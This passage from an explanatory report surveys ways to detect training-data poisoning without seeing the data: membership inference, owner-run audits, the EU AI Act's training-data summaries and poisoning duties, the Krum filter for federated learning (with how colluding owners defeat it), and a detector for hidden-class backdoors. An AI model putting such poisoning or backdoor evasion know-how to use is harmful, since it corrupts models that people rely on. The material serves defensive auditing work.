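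A contributor sees only their own examples, so they can't tell whether other contributors are honest. They can check their own labels for mistakes and sign their records. Signing the records makes the source-by-source test of Baracaldo and colleagues possible. They can also watermark their data and later test whether a model was trained on it, but that test wouldn't show whether the data were poisoned.

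### The outsider's problem

An outside auditor often has access to a model but not its training set, which rules out every method in the table. Reuel and colleagues describe this as the problem of identifying problematic data without access to the data. The auditor has to infer properties of the training set from the model's behaviour.

Membership inference estimates whether a particular example was in the training set. It works because models tend to respond differently to examples they have trained on, for instance with more confidence. Reuel and colleagues also list watermarks and influence functions, but warn that existing approaches lack robustness.

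These tools are better suited to copyright disputes than to availability poisoning. A photographer who suspects that a company used her picture already has the picture to test. An auditor looking for poison usually has no suspect example, and even reliable confirmation that a model was trained on one wouldn't show whether it harmed the model.

The auditor could instead ask the owner to run the test. Reuel and colleagues describe systems in which an outsider proposes a query, the owner approves it, and the outsider receives only the agreed result. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, similarly lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing the raw data. This arrangement could suit DIVA, since the owner would have to release only 28 complexity measures and an observed accuracy. The owner could also run the label-likelihood filter and release only its estimate of the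 poison rate.

The auditor would still need to know that the owner had run the test on the real training set. A dishonest owner could screen a clean dataset and train on another. Reuel and colleagues discuss a protocol from 2023 for proving that a given model came from a given dataset, but it has three limitations:

- The owner has to show the verifier the training data, the model's parameters and the code.
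- The protocol doesn't work when the data aren't fully known before training, as when a model keeps learning from new inputs.
- It can miss small additions of harmful data, such as those used to insert a backdoor.

Availability poisoning usually needs a larger share of the data than a backdoor does, so the last limitation may matter less here.

### Disclosure and poisoning under EU law

The European Union's AI Act now gives outsiders somewhat more information by requiring providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

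The European Commission's template requires a provider to name any public dataset that supplies more than 3% of the public data of one type, such as text or images. For pages it collected itself, the provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, or fewer if it is a small company. The provider doesn't have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources.

The summary gives too little information for any method in the table. For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so an outsider can't work out what share of the training set came from a given source. The template's questions about data processing concern copyright and illegal content, not poisoning. If someone discovers a poisoned public dataset, the summary might still help outsiders see which models used it, provided the dataset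 was large enough to be named.

Compliance has been uneven. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five published summaries. Four passed, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. In March 2026 they found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Their review is a form of outside audit, but it assesses the companies' disclosures, not the quality of the data.

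In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 went to companies that had not published detailed summaries. But Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for all requests, including those about safety and security.

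The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could perhaps ask how a provider screened its data, and it could run tests that need only a model. But its capacity is limited. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

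The Act deals with poisoning more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a detection method or a maximum error rate. Article 74 gives national authorities access to these systems' training, validation and test data where they need it for their work. An authority with that access could run most of the methods in the table.

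These duties do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Screening updates in federated learning

In federated learning, even the developer can't see the training data. Several owners, such as hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their records:

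1. A central server sends the current model to every owner.
2. Each owner trains it on their own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters.
3. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

In federated learning, the server can screen only the updates it receives from data owners. An owner can filter their own data before training, but a malicious owner wouldn't. Reuel and colleagues point out that federated learning also makes audits harder, because a developer can't show an auditor data it has never seen.

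Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed a check called Krum in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Suppose that $n$ owners return updates $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and that at most $f$ of them are malicious. Krum gives each update the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score instead of the average.

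With five owners, one of them malicious, each score uses the two closest updates. The model in this example has a single parameter for simplicity.

| Owner | Update | Two closest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.52 |
| E, malicious | −4.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 51.01 |

The plain average is 0.22, far from the honest owners' average of about 1.28. Krum picks B's update of 1.1.

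Krum makes the same kinds of assumptions as the filters for ordinary datasets. Whoever runs the server has to guess $f$, much as Trim's user has to guess the poison rate, and $n$ must be greater than $2f + 2$. If three of the five owners sent identical malicious updates, each would score 0 and the server would apply one of them.

The theory behind Krum also assumes that honest owners' data come from the same distribution. But D might be an honest hospital with unusual patients, whose updates Krum would keep passing over. Some federated systems encrypt updates so that the server learns only their sum, which protects the owners' privacy but prevents the server from comparing individual updates.

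### Testing only the finished model

Someone who has only a trained model may be able to find a behaviour that an attacker planted in it. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) studies an attack that hides an extra class in the training data under the label of a known one. For example, an attacker might add photographs of aeroplanes to a set of animal pictures and label them "bird". The model then classifies aeroplanes as birds but still recognises animals.

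The detector needs access to the model's internal features and 30 clean images of each known class. It searches for an input that the model classifies confidently even though it doesn't resemble any known class:

1. Use the clean images to find the internal features that the model relies on for each class, and average them to get a reference for that class.
2. Start with a random input $z$ and adjust it to reduce $C(z) + \beta H(z)$. Here $C(z)$ measures how closely the features of $z$ match the references, $H(z)$ measures how uncertain the model is about its class, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.
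3. Repeat the search from 64 starting points.
4. Among the inputs that the model classifies confidently, take the one with the lowest $C(z)$. Flag the model if this value is below a threshold, and report the class it assigned as the attacker's target.

A clean model should have no such input. In an attacked model, the search may find features of the hidden class. When aeroplanes were the hidden class, the resulting images often contained cross shapes that resembled a body and wings.

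Yang and colleagues tested 90 attacked models and ten clean ones on each of two image collections. The AUC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, while neither of two existing backdoor detectors scored above 0.60. With only ten clean models per collection, the false-positive rate is uncertain. The attack was also large, since half the training images labelled with the target class in the CIFAR-10 tests really belonged to the hidden class.

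Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, at 93.0% for attacked CIFAR-10 models and 93.5% for clean ones. The detector can therefore find an attack that does little to accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to work on availability poisoning, which Yang and colleagues mention but did not test. If an attacker swaps the labels on cats and dogs, the model makes mistakes on images from classes it knows. Those images have familiar features, so the search has no hidden class to find. The poison might also only make the model less certain, and the detector searches for confident answers.

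A person with clean images can measure a loss of accuracy more directly by running the model on them. With the 30 images from each of nine known classes, 270 in total, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 3.6 points of the true accuracy if that is 90%. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect would therefore notice a large loss.

Ordinary training should not produce a class that nobody declared, so finding one is evidence of bad data. Low accuracy would not reveal its cause, since it can also result from too few training examples, honest labeling mistakes or a hard task.
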